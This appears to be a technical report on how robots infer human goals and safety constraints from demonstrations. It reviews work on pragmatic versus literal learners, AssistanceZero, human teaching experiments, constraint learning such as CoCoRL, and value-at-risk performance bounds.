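| Her block | Literal robot's probability of "wide" | Chance that it responds at the side | Expected reward if she wants wide | Expected reward if she wants tall |
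|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side | 0.33 | 34% | 0.68 | 1.32 |
| Top | 0 | 88% | −0.24 | 1.76 |

The human now does better to place her block at the side if she wants the wide shape and on top if she wants the tall one. The expert was indifferent between the two positions for the tall shape, but the teaching human isn't, because a block on top makes the literal robot more likely to respond correctly. A pragmatic robot that sees a block at the side can therefore be certain that she wants the wide shape. It places its own block there too, and the team earns 2 whatever b was.

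Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this reasoning gives an optimal solution to the whole game, whatever its length, under two conditions. First, every goal must have at least one action that is best for the teaching human, and none of these actions may also be best under another goal. Second, after any of these actions, the team must still be able to earn as much total reward as if the robot had known the goal from the start. (A teacher who chooses only where her optimal demonstrations begin also gives up no reward.) The solution is optimal because the robot knows the goal after one action, so the team earns as much as a fully informed team, which is the most any team could earn. An algorithm can check both conditions quickly by going through the combinations of goals and actions.

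The conditions are restrictive. Every goal needs its own action, so a block with two possible positions can distinguish only two shapes. The paperclip example breaks both conditions. It has infinitely many preferences but only three human actions, and at θ = 0.49 the most useful signal reduces the immediate reward by 0.02.

The certainty also depends on the human being perfectly rational. If she is Boltzmann-rational in choosing between the values in the table, her β must exceed about 2.7 for a block at the side to make the pragmatic robot build the wide shape. The required β rises steeply if she imagines a literal robot that rarely errs. If that robot's β is 10, hers must exceed about 545.

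This happens because her signal relies on the imagined robot's mistakes. If the literal robot never made any, it would place its block on top when she placed hers at the side, and at the side when she placed hers on top. The result would always be the tall shape, so both positions would be equally good for her whichever shape she wanted. When the literal robot can make mistakes, it errs more often after a block at the side, because it is less certain what she wants. The side is therefore slightly better for her if she wants the wide shape, and the top is slightly better if she wants the tall one. A perfectly rational human would act on even a tiny difference, but a real person probably wouldn't notice it.

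Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call their pragmatic robot corrigible because the human can steer it to either shape from any starting belief. Corrigibility in this sense is narrower than accepting shutdown or obeying orders. It also depends on the human using the signals as the robot expects, and researchers disagree about whether a robot should rely on that. The paper tests the method only on the block task, without human participants.

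### Assistance with too many goals to list

A single action can't identify the human's goal when there are far more possible goals than actions. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) studies an assistance game of this kind in Minecraft, where a human builds a house and an assistant helps without seeing the plan. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses but only about 20,000 actions, most of which are usually unavailable at any given step. The team receives a reward of +1 for each correct change to a block and −1 for each wrong one.

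Laidlaw and colleagues simplify the game by fixing a model of the human and training the assistant to respond to it as well as possible. This turns the game into a POMDP in which the human is part of the environment. The simulated human doesn't adjust her teaching as the assistant improves, so this approach solves only the assistant's side of the game.

*AssistanceZero: Scalably Solving Assistance Games* first uses PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, to train the building assistant. PPO has to learn what the human wants and how to help at the same time. Early in training, most of the assistant's guesses are wrong and reduce its reward, so it learns to build almost nothing. The paper's own algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates the two problems. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each place and what the human will do next. The assistant uses these predictions to simulate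 many sequences of actions and chooses the one that looks best.

| Assistant | Human's building actions | Share of the house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | – |
| Best version of PPO | 191 | 7% |
| AssistanceZero | 158 | 27% |

These results are for a simulated human that learned to build by imitating people. Laidlaw and colleagues also compared ways of modelling the human by measuring how well each model predicted what five people did in 18 recorded house-building sessions. An experienced player acted as the assistant in half of the sessions.

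| Model of the human | Prediction error (lower is better) | House completed after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Approximately Boltzmann-rational | 12.23 | 99% |
| Trained to plan as well as possible | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitates the recordings | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitates the recordings and plans ahead | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The approximately Boltzmann-rational model predicted people's actions worst and worked much faster than they did. Pure imitation predicted their actions best, but its small errors accumulated and it fell behind. Combining imitation with planning predicted nearly as well and came closest to people's building speed, so Laidlaw and colleagues used this combination to train their final assistant. These results are evidence against the usual model of noisy demonstrators, at least for long tasks with thousands of possible actions.

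In the user study, 16 people each built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it once alone and once each with AssistanceZero, an expert human assistant, and an assistant trained by imitation. The order varied between participants, who didn't know which assistant they had. The imitation-trained assistant had first learned to predict a simulated human's actions without seeing the plan, and then to copy the experienced player in the recordings.

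| Assistant | Average helpfulness rating out of 5 |
|---|---|
| Trained by imitation | 1.7 |
| AssistanceZero | 3.1 |
| Expert human | 4.0 |

Participants also needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. The imitating assistant was a weak comparison because it had very few recordings of assistance to learn from. The study doesn't include an assistant trained on people's ratings, which is how developers train many chatbots.

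Participants were particularly impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. If it built walls too high and the human broke one of the extra blocks, the assistant removed the rest. The human had to remove that block anyway, so the assistant could learn from her action whether or not she meant it as a lesson.

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that the same approach could train language-model assistants, with messages as the actions and a description of the user's task as the hidden goal. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) applies assistance games to conversations in this way. It prompts a language model with a possible intention and uses the model's replies to predict what a user with that intention would write. The assistant can then judge whether a clarifying question is worth asking, but that judgment is only as accurate as the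 simulation of the user.

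## How people teach, and what happens when a learner misjudges their intent

Most of the teachers described so far were programs or idealised partners that knew how the learner would interpret them. A robot that treats people's actions as lessons will make mistakes if real people teach differently, or aren't teaching at all.

### How people show someone a task

Ho and colleagues compared people who were doing a task with people who were showing it to someone else. Their model of showing starts from a literal learner, which watches a sequence of actions j and uses Bayes' theorem to calculate the probability of each reward function R. The teacher then favours sequences that would make this learner believe in the true reward:

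P(teacher shows j | R) = P(R | j)^α / Σ P(R | j′)^α

The sum runs over all sequences j′ she could show, and α sets how selective she is. At α = 0 she picks at random, and as α grows she picks the most convincing sequence more often. The formula doesn't include the task reward. It accounts for inefficiency only by leaving out sequences that are very long or that someone doing the task would be unlikely to produce.

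In the park, a literal learner gives "permitted" a probability of 1 after seeing the walker on the grass and 1/3 after seeing her on the pavement. If the grass is permitted, a teacher with α = 1 therefore crosses it 1 / (1 + 1/3) = 75% of the time, and one with α = 3 crosses it 96% of the time. The teacher who always crosses is the limit as α grows.

Ho and colleagues tested the model in two experiments, each with 60 people recruited online. In the goal experiment, participants moved through a grid with three possible goals. Some earned a bonus for reaching the right goal themselves, and others for how well a partner did after watching them. One goal was above and to the right of the start, and another was in the lower right corner. Someone heading for the upper goal could go right first, but would then seem to be heading for the lower one, so going up first was clearer. Participants demonstrating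 for a partner chose the clearer route 1.82 times per goal on average, compared with 1.05 for those only doing the task. The demonstrators also swerved more often on the way to the lower goal, which the model hadn't predicted.

The other experiment was about rewards. The grid had orange, purple and blue tiles. Each colour was either safe (0 points) or dangerous (−2 points), so there were eight possible reward functions. Finishing a round earned 10 points. All participants knew which colours were safe. Those in the showing group also knew that another person would watch them and then move through a different grid, and that the watcher's points would be added to the participant's bonus.

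| Average per participant | Doing | Showing |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to a square already visited | 0.10 | 1.38 |
| Share of steps on coloured tiles, after the first one | 82% | 87% |
| Variety of coloured tiles visited (entropy) | 0.39 | 0.50 |

When people were teaching, they looped back and forth over safe colours and stayed on them even when white tiles were available. The teaching model explained this better than an ordinary planning model did, even when the planning model could be as noisy as necessary, so the behaviour wasn't just careless. The two groups earned about the same number of points because neither safe tiles nor extra steps lost them any.

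Ho and colleagues also gave the demonstrations to maximum-likelihood IRL, a standard algorithm that treats every demonstrator as literal. It recovered the true rewards better from showing than from doing, so a learner can benefit from teaching without knowing that it is being taught. However, the researchers had ruled out positive rewards for the coloured tiles. This probably helped, because a literal learner that sees someone circling over orange tiles could otherwise conclude that orange is valuable rather than safe.

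### What observers gain from knowing that someone is teaching

In *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2018) showed the same recordings to new participants. Each participant watched one demonstration and judged which colours were safe. Half were also told that their partner knew about them and was trying to show them the answer.

Observers benefited more from the demonstrator's behaviour than from knowing the demonstrator's intent. Those who watched someone showing the task had 1.5 times the odds of a correct judgement, compared with those who watched someone doing it. Knowing the intent multiplied the odds by only 1.14. If an observer would otherwise be right 75% of the time, showing would raise this to 82%, while knowing the intent would raise it to 77%.

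The study found no significant difference in the benefit of this information between partners who were teaching and partners who were only doing the task. But the estimate of the difference was imprecise, and observers may have paid closer attention when they heard that someone was trying to help them. The result is therefore only weak evidence that people can safely treat any demonstration as a lesson.

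In *Communication in Action*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020) added an experiment in which demonstrators had to convey how the environment worked. Green tiles could make a player jump over the next square. "Strong" tiles did so three quarters of the time and "weak" ones a quarter of the time. Players lost 10 points for landing on a red square. Demonstrators who were showing a partner which kind of tile it was would win or lose 50 points depending on whether the partner could tell. They tried to jump over red squares more often than those who were only playing, risking some of their own points to inform the partner. A jump like this makes sense mainly if the tile is strong, so an observer can infer what the player believes about the tile even when the jump fails.

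Showing more than doubled the odds that an observer would give the right answer. But knowing that the partner was teaching made no difference this time. Ho and colleagues suggest that this knowledge had less room to help because observers chose between only two possibilities instead of eight.

Knowing the intent can matter more when the action has no obvious purpose. The same paper discusses a study by Butler and Markman, in which an experimenter who was tidying up placed a block on some paperclips, and the paperclips stuck to it. Four-year-olds then received similar blocks that weren't magnetic. They tried harder to pick up paperclips with these blocks if the experimenter had said "Look, watch this" than if she had put the block down deliberately without addressing them. From her words, the children could tell that the action was meant for them. A robot could use similar cues to infer whether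 someone is teaching, instead of relying on the movements alone.

### Four pairings of demonstrator and learner

If a robot can't tell whether someone is teaching, its designer has to decide which assumption is safer. Milli and Dragan compare the four possible pairings. Let U(demonstrator, learner) be the payoff that both receive, which can be either the reward the learner earns or the accuracy of its inference. They prove that

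U(teacher, pragmatic) ≥ U(teacher, literal) ≥ U(literal, literal) ≥ U(literal, pragmatic)

The proof takes one line for each inequality:

1. The pragmatic learner is the best response to the teacher, so no other learner does better with her.
2. The teacher chooses her behaviour to help the literal learner, so she does at least as well with it as the literal demonstrator does.
3. The literal learner is the best response to the literal demonstrator, so no other learner does better with her.

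The ranking holds even if the teacher is imperfect, as long as a literal learner does at least as well with her as with a demonstrator who ignores the learner. A learner can misjudge intent by taking a teacher literally, which is the second pairing in the ranking, or by taking a literal demonstrator for a teacher, which is the last. Taking a teacher literally is never the worse mistake. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) states that taking a literal demonstrator for a teacher "always performs worse", but the theorem also allows the two to be equal.

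A designer chooses the learner but not the demonstrator, so the more useful comparison is between two learners that face the same person. The pragmatic learner has an advantage with teachers, G = U(teacher, pragmatic) − U(teacher, literal). It has a disadvantage with literal demonstrators, D = U(literal, literal) − U(literal, pragmatic). The proof shows that neither G nor D is negative, but not which one is larger. It therefore favours the literal learner in the worst case, but not necessarily on average. If both differences are positive, the pragmatic learner does better on average when the share of demonstrators who teach is above

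D / (G + D)

### How many demonstrators have to teach

The original fork in the park, where the two routes are equally long, can show how large this share might be. The calculations are this report's own, not results from the paper. The learner starts with even odds that the grass is permitted or forbidden, then watches one walk. Its error is the squared difference between 1 and the probability it gives to the truth, averaged over the two cases.

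| Demonstrator | Learner | Error if permitted | Error if forbidden | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | Pragmatic | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Teacher | Literal | 0 | 1/9 | 1/18 |
| Literal | Literal | 2/9 | 1/9 | 1/6 |
| Literal | Pragmatic | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 |

The last row has the largest error because a literal walker takes the pavement half the time when the grass is permitted, and the pragmatic learner then becomes certain that the grass is forbidden.

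Pragmatic interpretation reduces the average error by 1/18 if the walker is teaching and increases it by 1/12 if she isn't, so it lowers the error overall only if more than (1/12) / (1/18 + 1/12) = 60% of walkers are teaching. Teaching also helps a literal learner, whose error falls from 1/6 to 1/18, two thirds of the possible reduction, even though it interprets the walker the same way as before.

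A learner that knows the share of walkers who teach, but not which ones they are, can do better than either.

| Share who teach | Literal learner | Pragmatic learner | Learner that knows the share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.167 | 0.250 | 0.167 |
| 50% | 0.111 | 0.125 | 0.100 |
| 60% | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.083 |
| 70% | 0.089 | 0.075 | 0.065 |
| 100% | 0.056 | 0 | 0 |

The threshold also depends on what the robot does with its belief. In the far corner, where the pavement route is one step longer, both robots go round after seeing a walk on the pavement, so the mistake has no effect. If the pavement route is two steps longer, the literal robot takes the shortcut and the pragmatic robot goes round. The literal robot has an average regret of 0.13 with either kind of walker. The pragmatic robot has no regret with a teacher and an average of 0.38 with a literal walker, so it has lower average regret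 than the literal robot only if more than 66% of walkers are teachers.

A literal walker might take the pavement first and cross the grass the next time. A teacher would never do both, so the pragmatic learner would rule out both "permitted" and "forbidden". It can avoid this contradiction by allowing for the possibility that the walker isn't teaching. In *Communication in Action*, Ho and colleagues simulated an observer that did this by inferring the reward and the demonstrator's intent together. It learned more from people who were showing than from people who were doing, and gave a higher probability to teaching when people had been asked to teach.

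### The test on human demonstrations

Milli and Dragan tested their ranking on the coloured-tile demonstrations. They had a literal and a pragmatic learner pick the most likely of the eight reward functions for each demonstration, and counted how often each learner was right. The pragmatic learner used the later model by Ho and colleagues, in which a teacher weighs the task reward against the learner's belief.

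As the theorem predicts, the pragmatic learner did significantly worse with people who were only doing the task than the literal learner did with people who were teaching. But the pragmatic learner should have done best with the teachers, and the literal learner was slightly more accurate even with them, though not significantly. The result is therefore better evidence that pragmatic interpretation didn't help than that it did harm.

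When Milli and Dragan simulated teachers who followed the model exactly, the pragmatic learner did better than the literal one, so the problem must have been that real people differed from the model. One possible reason is that some participants weren't teaching, even though they were asked to. The teaching model fit better than the literal model for only 70.0% of the showing group, while the literal model fit better for 89.7% of the doing group. If a robot met equal numbers from both groups, the teaching model would fit better for only about 40% of them, which is well below the break-even share in the park.

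Milli and Dragan then simulated a group in which only 70% followed the teaching model. The pragmatic learner's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points, to 90%, while the literal learner's hardly changed. The pragmatic learner was still more accurate, so the mixture of literal people and teachers explains only part of what happened with real demonstrations.

They also tested a mixture model, in which people switch between teaching and doing from one action to the next. The mixture that fit best overall used the teaching model for half of the actions, but even a mixture with 1% of either model fit much better than the other model alone. This is probably because each pure model gives some real actions a probability close to zero, and one such action can make the model fit a whole demonstration badly. Adding 1% of a model that gives the action an ordinary probability prevents this. But when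 the pragmatic learner used the mixture as its model of people, its inferences didn't improve.

Milli and Dragan conclude that people must also differ from the model in other, unknown ways, and that the literal learner is more robust to these differences. For example, people might have considered fewer routes than the model allows. The survey describes work by Freedman and colleagues in which a learner's mistakes about which options a person was choosing from could change its performance drastically or do no harm at all. The pragmatic learner's poor result could also be specific to this teaching model. Ho and colleagues had chosen its parameters to make simulated demonstrations resemble people's, not to help a learner infer rewards accurately.

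### Why a model that predicts better can infer worse

A model of a demonstrator predicts behaviour from the reward, but a learner uses it to infer the reward from behaviour. Milli and Dragan give an example, with two possible rewards, three possible behaviours and nine observations, in which the model that predicts behaviour better is worse for inferring the reward. The example works the same way if the two rewards correspond to grass being permitted or forbidden, and each walker crosses the grass, turns back at the fork or takes the pavement.

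| | Crosses | Turns back | Takes the pavement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observations when permitted | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Observations when forbidden | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Both models, if permitted | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Model 1, if forbidden | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Model 2, if forbidden | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

We measure how well a model predicts behaviour by multiplying the probabilities it gives to the nine observations. The product is (2/3)⁶(1/3)³ = 0.0033 for model 1 and (2/3)⁴(1/3)⁵ = 0.0008 for model 2. Model 1's product is four times higher, mainly because it predicts that most people will take the pavement when the grass is forbidden.

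To measure inference, we multiply the probabilities that a learner using the model gives to the true reward after each observation, starting from even odds. Crossing the grass proves that it is permitted and taking the pavement proves that it is forbidden, whichever model the learner uses. Only the three walkers who turn back make a difference. Model 1 gives each reward a probability of 1/2 for them, so its total is (1/2)³ = 0.125. Model 2 gives "forbidden" 2/3 and "permitted" 1/3. The grass was forbidden for two of the three walkers, so its total is (1/3)(2/3)² = 0.148. Model 2 predicts worse but infers better. (The paper prints the last exponent as 3, which would reverse the result, but its own tables give 2.)

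The example depends on the learner having the wrong prior. The grass was forbidden in six of the nine observations, but the learner starts at even odds, and model 2's error happens to compensate for this. With a prior of 2/3 for "forbidden", model 1 scores 0.148 and model 2 only 0.128. A wrong prior can't explain what went wrong with the coloured tiles, because each of the eight reward functions came up equally often and the learners gave them equal priors.

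Even when the prior is right, a model that predicts behavior better can also be worse for inference. Suppose walkers cross the grass 80% of the time if it is permitted and 20% if it is forbidden, and always keep to the left of their path 90% of the time. A model that gets the side right but gives each route a 50% chance, whatever the rule, predicts the walks better than one that gets the route right but gives each side a 50% chance. Its typical (geometric mean) probability per walk is 0.36, compared with 0.30, but a learner can't use it to infer whether crossing is permitted. Similarly, a teaching model could predict better by expecting people to loop, but still be wrong about which loops they make under which reward.

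Milli and Dragan suggest choosing the model that makes the true rewards most probable, instead of the one that best predicts behaviour. This is harder to compute because every change to the model affects the probabilities of all the rewards the learner is comparing. It also requires demonstrations for which the true reward is already known.

### The case for pragmatic learners

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac respond that a pragmatic robot is more responsive to people's cues, and so gives them more control, whether or not its model of them is accurate. They add that pragmatic robots avoid some of the overconfidence of literal ones. In the block task, for example, a literal robot that expects the tall shape will build it whatever the human does. But they calculate the pragmatic robot's beliefs only for a human who teaches as the robot expects.

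The payoffs with a literal human follow from the same rules. Like the earlier figures, they were calculated for this report. They assume that the robot initially gives the wide shape a probability of 0.2 and that neither player makes mistakes.

| Human | Shape she wants | Reward with a literal robot | Reward with a pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal | Wide | 0 | 2 |
| Literal | Tall | 2 | 1 on average |
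| Teacher | Wide | 0 | 2 |
| Teacher | Tall | 2 | 2 |

The pragmatic robot helps anyone who wants the wide shape, even if she isn't trying to teach. But a literal human who wants the tall shape puts her block at the side half the time, and the pragmatic robot then builds the wide one. If one person in five wants the wide shape, switching from the literal robot to the pragmatic one lowers the average reward for literal humans from 1.6 to 1.2 and raises it for teachers from 1.6 to 2. The pragmatic robot is therefore better on average if more than half of the people teach.

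This threshold depends on how common the wide shape is. If 30% of people want it, the pragmatic robot needs about 14% of people to be teachers. If 5% want it, the robot needs about 89%, because many more of the literal people want the tall shape and could receive the wrong one.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac are therefore right that the pragmatic robot gives people more control in this task, since anyone who knows the signals can get either shape. Milli and Dragan's theorem is instead about the average result when people behave as they already do. More control helps someone who is willing to learn the signals, but it can make things worse for someone who doesn't know that her choice of position means anything. The block experiment had no human participants, so it can't show how quickly people would learn the signals or how often they would send one by accident.

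In simulations, a teacher and a pragmatic learner work well together when each behaves as the other expects. In *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments* (2022), pragmatic learners with teachers learned to reach all their goals reliably in half the time that literal learners needed with ordinary demonstrators. The teachers were also programs, so Milli and Dragan's concern about real people remains.

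Milli and Dragan propose improving the human's teaching instead of the robot's interpretation, perhaps by building simpler robots that are easier to teach. A robot could also guide its teachers. *Active Robot Curriculum Learning from Online Human Demonstrations* (2025) describes a user study of this idea with a simulated robot arm. People first give the ten demonstrations they think will help the robot most, and later demonstrate from starting positions that the robot selects. They then choose their own demonstrations again, on the same task and on a similar one, so the researchers can measure whether the guidance made them better teachers.

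People can also teach with words. *Show or Tell?* (2020) used a cooperative game to compare demonstrations with language when teacher and learner perceived things differently. This mismatch harmed teaching through language more, but demonstrations were less likely to convey subtle information. A robot whose sensors differ from human eyes may therefore learn the main points more reliably from a demonstration but still need an explanation for the finer ones.

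## What the demonstrator's quality and intent mean for safety

A robot with a slightly wrong reward function usually does its job a little badly. Mistakes matter more when some of its possible actions are dangerous, and the reward a demonstrator earned is then only one of the things that make her good to learn from.

A demonstration is safe if it stays within every limit that matters, and optimal if it earns the most reward available within those limits. It can also reveal where the danger lies. A driver who crawls along a mountain road in second gear is safe but far from optimal. An expert may drive the same road safely and optimally for years without showing her passenger which part of the verge would give way. A driver who slides into the ditch shows where the verge gives way, but a learner should not copy him.

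### Forbidden or just unrewarding

Suppose the park has a frozen pond and an expert never goes near it. The ice may be too thin to walk on, or there may be nothing there that she wants. Both explanations predict the same walks, and a robot that runs the same errands behaves well under either. The difference matters when someone sends the robot to fetch a ball from the far bank. A valuable enough ball justifies crossing the ice if crossing is just unrewarding, but not if it's forbidden.

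Constraint inference is the problem of learning such limits from behaviour. Many methods assume that the learner already knows the reward and look for higher-reward options that the expert didn't take. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) samples routes with a higher reward than the expert's. Because the expert is assumed to take the highest-reward safe route, each of these must be unsafe somewhere. The method then searches for a set of unsafe places that includes at least one on each sampled route and none that the expert visited. If a shortcut crosses four squares of ice and other demonstrations have already covered three of them, the fourth must be unsafe. If they have covered none, the learner knows only that at least one of the four is unsafe.

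This reasoning works only if a useful route crosses the pond. Otherwise, the expert's walks are no evidence about the ice. The expert must also be close to optimal, because if she went round out of habit, the learner would wrongly infer a hazard. Chou and colleagues report that they can modify the method for suboptimal demonstrators. One way would be to give the learner a limit on how far the demonstrator falls short of optimal. If the learner knows that a walker never wastes more than one step, any route that would have saved her two or more must be unsafe.

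A learner can also look for the constraints that best explain the behaviour. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) builds on a method by Scobee and Sastry, which starts with no constraints and repeatedly adds the one that makes the demonstrations most probable. Suppose the walker can reach the gate in two steps over the ice, three on the pavement or five through a rose garden. She picks a permitted route with probability proportional to exp(−steps), and in every demonstration she takes the pavement.

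| What the learner forbids | Probability of the pavement route |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 26% |
| The ice | 88% |
| The ice and the rose garden | 100% |

The learner forbids the ice first, which is sensible. But forbidding the rose garden raises the probability again, as would forbidding anything else the walker hasn't used. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) write in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* that constraint learning typically makes this mistake and forbids everything the expert didn't do. They address it by using demonstrations of different tasks. Someone who wants to see the roses walks through the garden, which shows that it's permitted, while someone in a hurry who still goes round the pond provides further evidence that the ice is forbidden.

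### Why a penalty can't always replace a limit

In practice, people want different things, and the learner rarely knows what each of them wants. Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, study people who have different, unknown rewards but respect the same limits. They use a constrained MDP, which adds one or more costs to the usual rewards. A policy π is safe if the expected total J of each cost stays within its limit L:

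J₁(π) ≤ L₁, J₂(π) ≤ L₂, …

Lindner and colleagues prove that ordinary IRL, with a negative reward standing for the danger, can fail even when the demonstrator is perfect. Suppose the lawn survives as long as each person crosses it on at most 20% of their walks. A walker who enjoys the grass crosses it on exactly 20% and goes around it on the rest. A learner that doesn't account for limits infers from this mix that the two routes are equally good. A robot with that reward function can then cross the lawn every time, and kill it, without losing any reward.

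One shared penalty for everybody doesn't solve this. Two walkers who follow the same rule both stop at 20%, even if one values crossing at 1 more than the pavement and the other values it at 3 more. A penalty of 1 for the grass would explain the first walker's mixture of routes, but only a penalty of 3 would explain the second's.

### A safe set from safe demonstrations

The method that Lindner and colleagues propose, CoCoRL, doesn't try to work out what anyone wants. It assumes that each cost is a weighted sum of features, with weights and limits that the learner doesn't know. If a robot mixes two policies, the cost of the mixture is then the average of their costs:

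λJ(π₁) + (1 − λ)J(π₂) ≤ L whenever J(π₁) ≤ L and J(π₂) ≤ L

Any mixture of safe policies is safe, so the learner calculates every demonstrator's feature totals and treats all weighted averages of these totals as its safe set. It then looks for the policy with totals in that set that earns the most reward for its own task.

Suppose people who collect litter in the park must follow two rules. They may spend at most 4 minutes per round on the grass, and they may make at most 8 units of noise. A minute on the grass makes 1 unit of noise, and a minute beside the school makes 2. Everyone collects one bag per minute in either place.

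| Collector | Minutes on the grass | Minutes beside the school | Noise | Bags | Safe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 7 | 4 | Yes |
| B | 3 | 1 | 5 | 4 | Yes |
| C | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | Yes |
| D | 6 | 1 | 8 | 7 | No |

None of the safe collectors is optimal, since 4 minutes on the grass and 2 beside the school would yield 6 bags within both limits. A robot that has watched only A, B and C can mix A's and B's rounds and collect 4 bags. This is certain to be safe, even though the robot knows neither limit, but it yields 2 bags fewer than the optimum. Lindner and colleagues prove that no set of policies larger than the mixtures of the demonstrated rounds is guaranteed safe, because for any policy outside those mixtures there are possible limits that the demonstrators respect and the policy breaks.

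Adding D removes the guarantee. The robot now copies D's round, because it has the most bags, and spends 2 minutes too long on the grass. D's round is exactly at the noise limit, so checking noise alone would not reveal the violation. A mixture of half A's round and half D's would be safe, with 3.5 minutes on the grass and 7.5 units of noise, but half B's and half D's would spend 4.5 minutes on the grass, which is too long. The learner can't tell which mixture is safe because it knows neither limit.

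Once an unsafe demonstration has been included in the learner's safe set, more safe demonstrations can't correct the error, because new demonstrations can only enlarge the set. If the learner sets too low a bound on how far demonstrators fall short of optimal, it excludes the true reward, and more correct data can't restore it. The learner could guard against unsafe demonstrations by discarding unusual ones, but this would also discard those of the rare expert who works close to the safety limits, which enlarge the safe set most.

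The limits apply to averages, so the mixture of A and D counts as safe even though it spends 6 minutes on the grass in every other round. For a hazard that nobody should enter, the limit must be zero. Costs can't be negative, so an average of zero means no visits. A single visit by any demonstrator puts the hazard into the safe set.

Estimating the feature totals accurately enough for a guarantee also takes a lot of data. With two features, two limits, three demonstrators and γ = 0.9, the paper's formula requires about 4,800 recorded rounds from each demonstrator to keep any excess below 0.1 with 95% confidence, where the largest possible total cost is 10.

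Lindner and colleagues tested CoCoRL on slippery 10-by-10 grids with 20 goals and limits on how often the agent could visit 10 of the squares. Over 100 random runs, its policies were consistently safe and approached the best safe policy as the number of demonstrations grew. All three IRL methods failed to learn safe policies, even the one that knew each demonstrator's true reward. Copying the best demonstrated policy worked as well as CoCoRL on these grids, but the copied policies broke the visit limits when the floor was no longer slippery.

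In a simulated road junction, CoCoRL needed about 200 demonstrations to earn high rewards. The IRL drivers usually avoided crashes but ignored speed limits and safe distances when these conflicted with the reward. CoCoRL avoided such violations partly because the car stopped before the junction, earning nothing, when the program couldn't find a policy inside the safe set. The demonstrators were programs that kept to the limits, and the paper lists the assumption of safe demonstrations as a main limitation.

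Newer methods keep this assumption. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) describes a procedure for known rewards that alternates between training a policy to maximize reward under the current constraint and training a classifier to separate the states this policy visits from those the expert visits. States that the policy visits but the expert does not are classified as unsafe. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2025), in *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning*, instead train a policy to comply with the demonstrated constraints as it imitates, and report that it handles several types of constraint at once. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (2026) learns collision-avoidance constraints for a quadcopter and a swimming robot.

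### Showing where the edge is

A teacher who knows the limits can enlarge a learner's safe set by demonstrating behaviour close to them. One round with 4 minutes on the grass and 2 minutes beside the school would let the litter robot collect all 6 bags. With a physical hazard, though, a demonstration near the edge can go over it. A teacher who knows exactly where the ice becomes thin could still step onto it if her path varies around the line she aims for with a standard deviation of half a metre.

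| Distance she aims to keep from the thin ice | Chance of straying onto it in one walk | In ten walks |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m | 0.1% | 1% |
| 1 m | 2% | 21% |
| 0.5 m | 16% | 82% |

If the demonstrator walks closer to the thin ice, the robot will avoid less of the good ice unnecessarily, but she is more likely to fall in. If she strays onto the thin ice and it holds, a robot that trusts every demonstration will treat that ice as safe.

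She can avoid this risk by passing up a shortcut. If she has to reach the other bank and walks all the way round instead of crossing the ice, a learner that knows she is in a hurry can infer that the ice is dangerous, even though nobody has stepped on it. In *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025), the learner sets up such situations by repeatedly choosing a start and a goal for the next demonstration to reduce its uncertainty about the constraint.

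Teaching by detour is physically safer but depends on more assumptions. CoCoRL requires only that the demonstrated behaviour be safe, whereas a detour is evidence that the shortcut is unsafe only if the walker would otherwise have taken it. A teacher could also walk up to the edge and turn back. A pragmatic learner could take the turning point as the boundary, but it might do the same with someone who turned back for an unrelated reason.

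### Bounding the loss before acting

A learner that doesn't know the limits can still estimate how much it might lose by acting on what it believes now. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, do this with value-at-risk, a measure from finance. The 95% value-at-risk is the smallest loss that the learner is at least 95% sure it won't exceed. The learner calculates it in four steps:

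1. It draws many reward functions from its posterior.
2. For each one, it works out the regret of the policy it plans to use.
3. It sorts these regrets from smallest to largest.
4. It takes the one 95% of the way up the list, or slightly higher to allow for the limited number of samples.

With 1,000 samples, the learner uses the 961st-smallest regret as the bound instead of the 950th, which gives 95% confidence that sampling error hasn't made the bound too low.

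On 200 random grids, the bound averaged 0.94 after one demonstration and 0.13 after nine, and it was correct in 98% of cases. An older bound by Syed and Schapire was 142.6 after one demonstration and 47.5 after nine. No policy in these grids can lose more than 10, so the older bound was uninformative, and it would have needed 23,146 demonstrations to fall to 0.94.

Brown and Niekum also ranked three driving policies after a single demonstration by a driver who changed lanes at random but never hit anyone. They compared their bound with one based only on how often each feature occurs.

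| Policy | Collisions | Value-at-risk bound | Feature-count bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids cars and prefers the right lane | 0 | 0.85 | 5.51 |
| Stays on the road and ignores other cars | 13.65 | 1.09 | 1.93 |
| Stays on the road and tries to hit cars | 42.75 | 2.44 | 4.11 |

The feature-count bound rated the safe policy as the worst. That policy preferred the right lane, and because a car is always in some lane but only occasionally in a collision, its feature counts differed most from the demonstration's. The value-at-risk bound accounts for the driver's choices, which would be very unlikely under rewards that favour collisions.

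Value-at-risk is a weak safety measure in one respect, because it ignores the size of losses beyond its threshold. If a robot gives 4% probability to a reward function under which its plan is a catastrophe, the 95% value-at-risk can still be zero. Brown and Niekum mention conditional value-at-risk as an alternative, which averages the losses in the worst 5% of cases and so would include the catastrophe.

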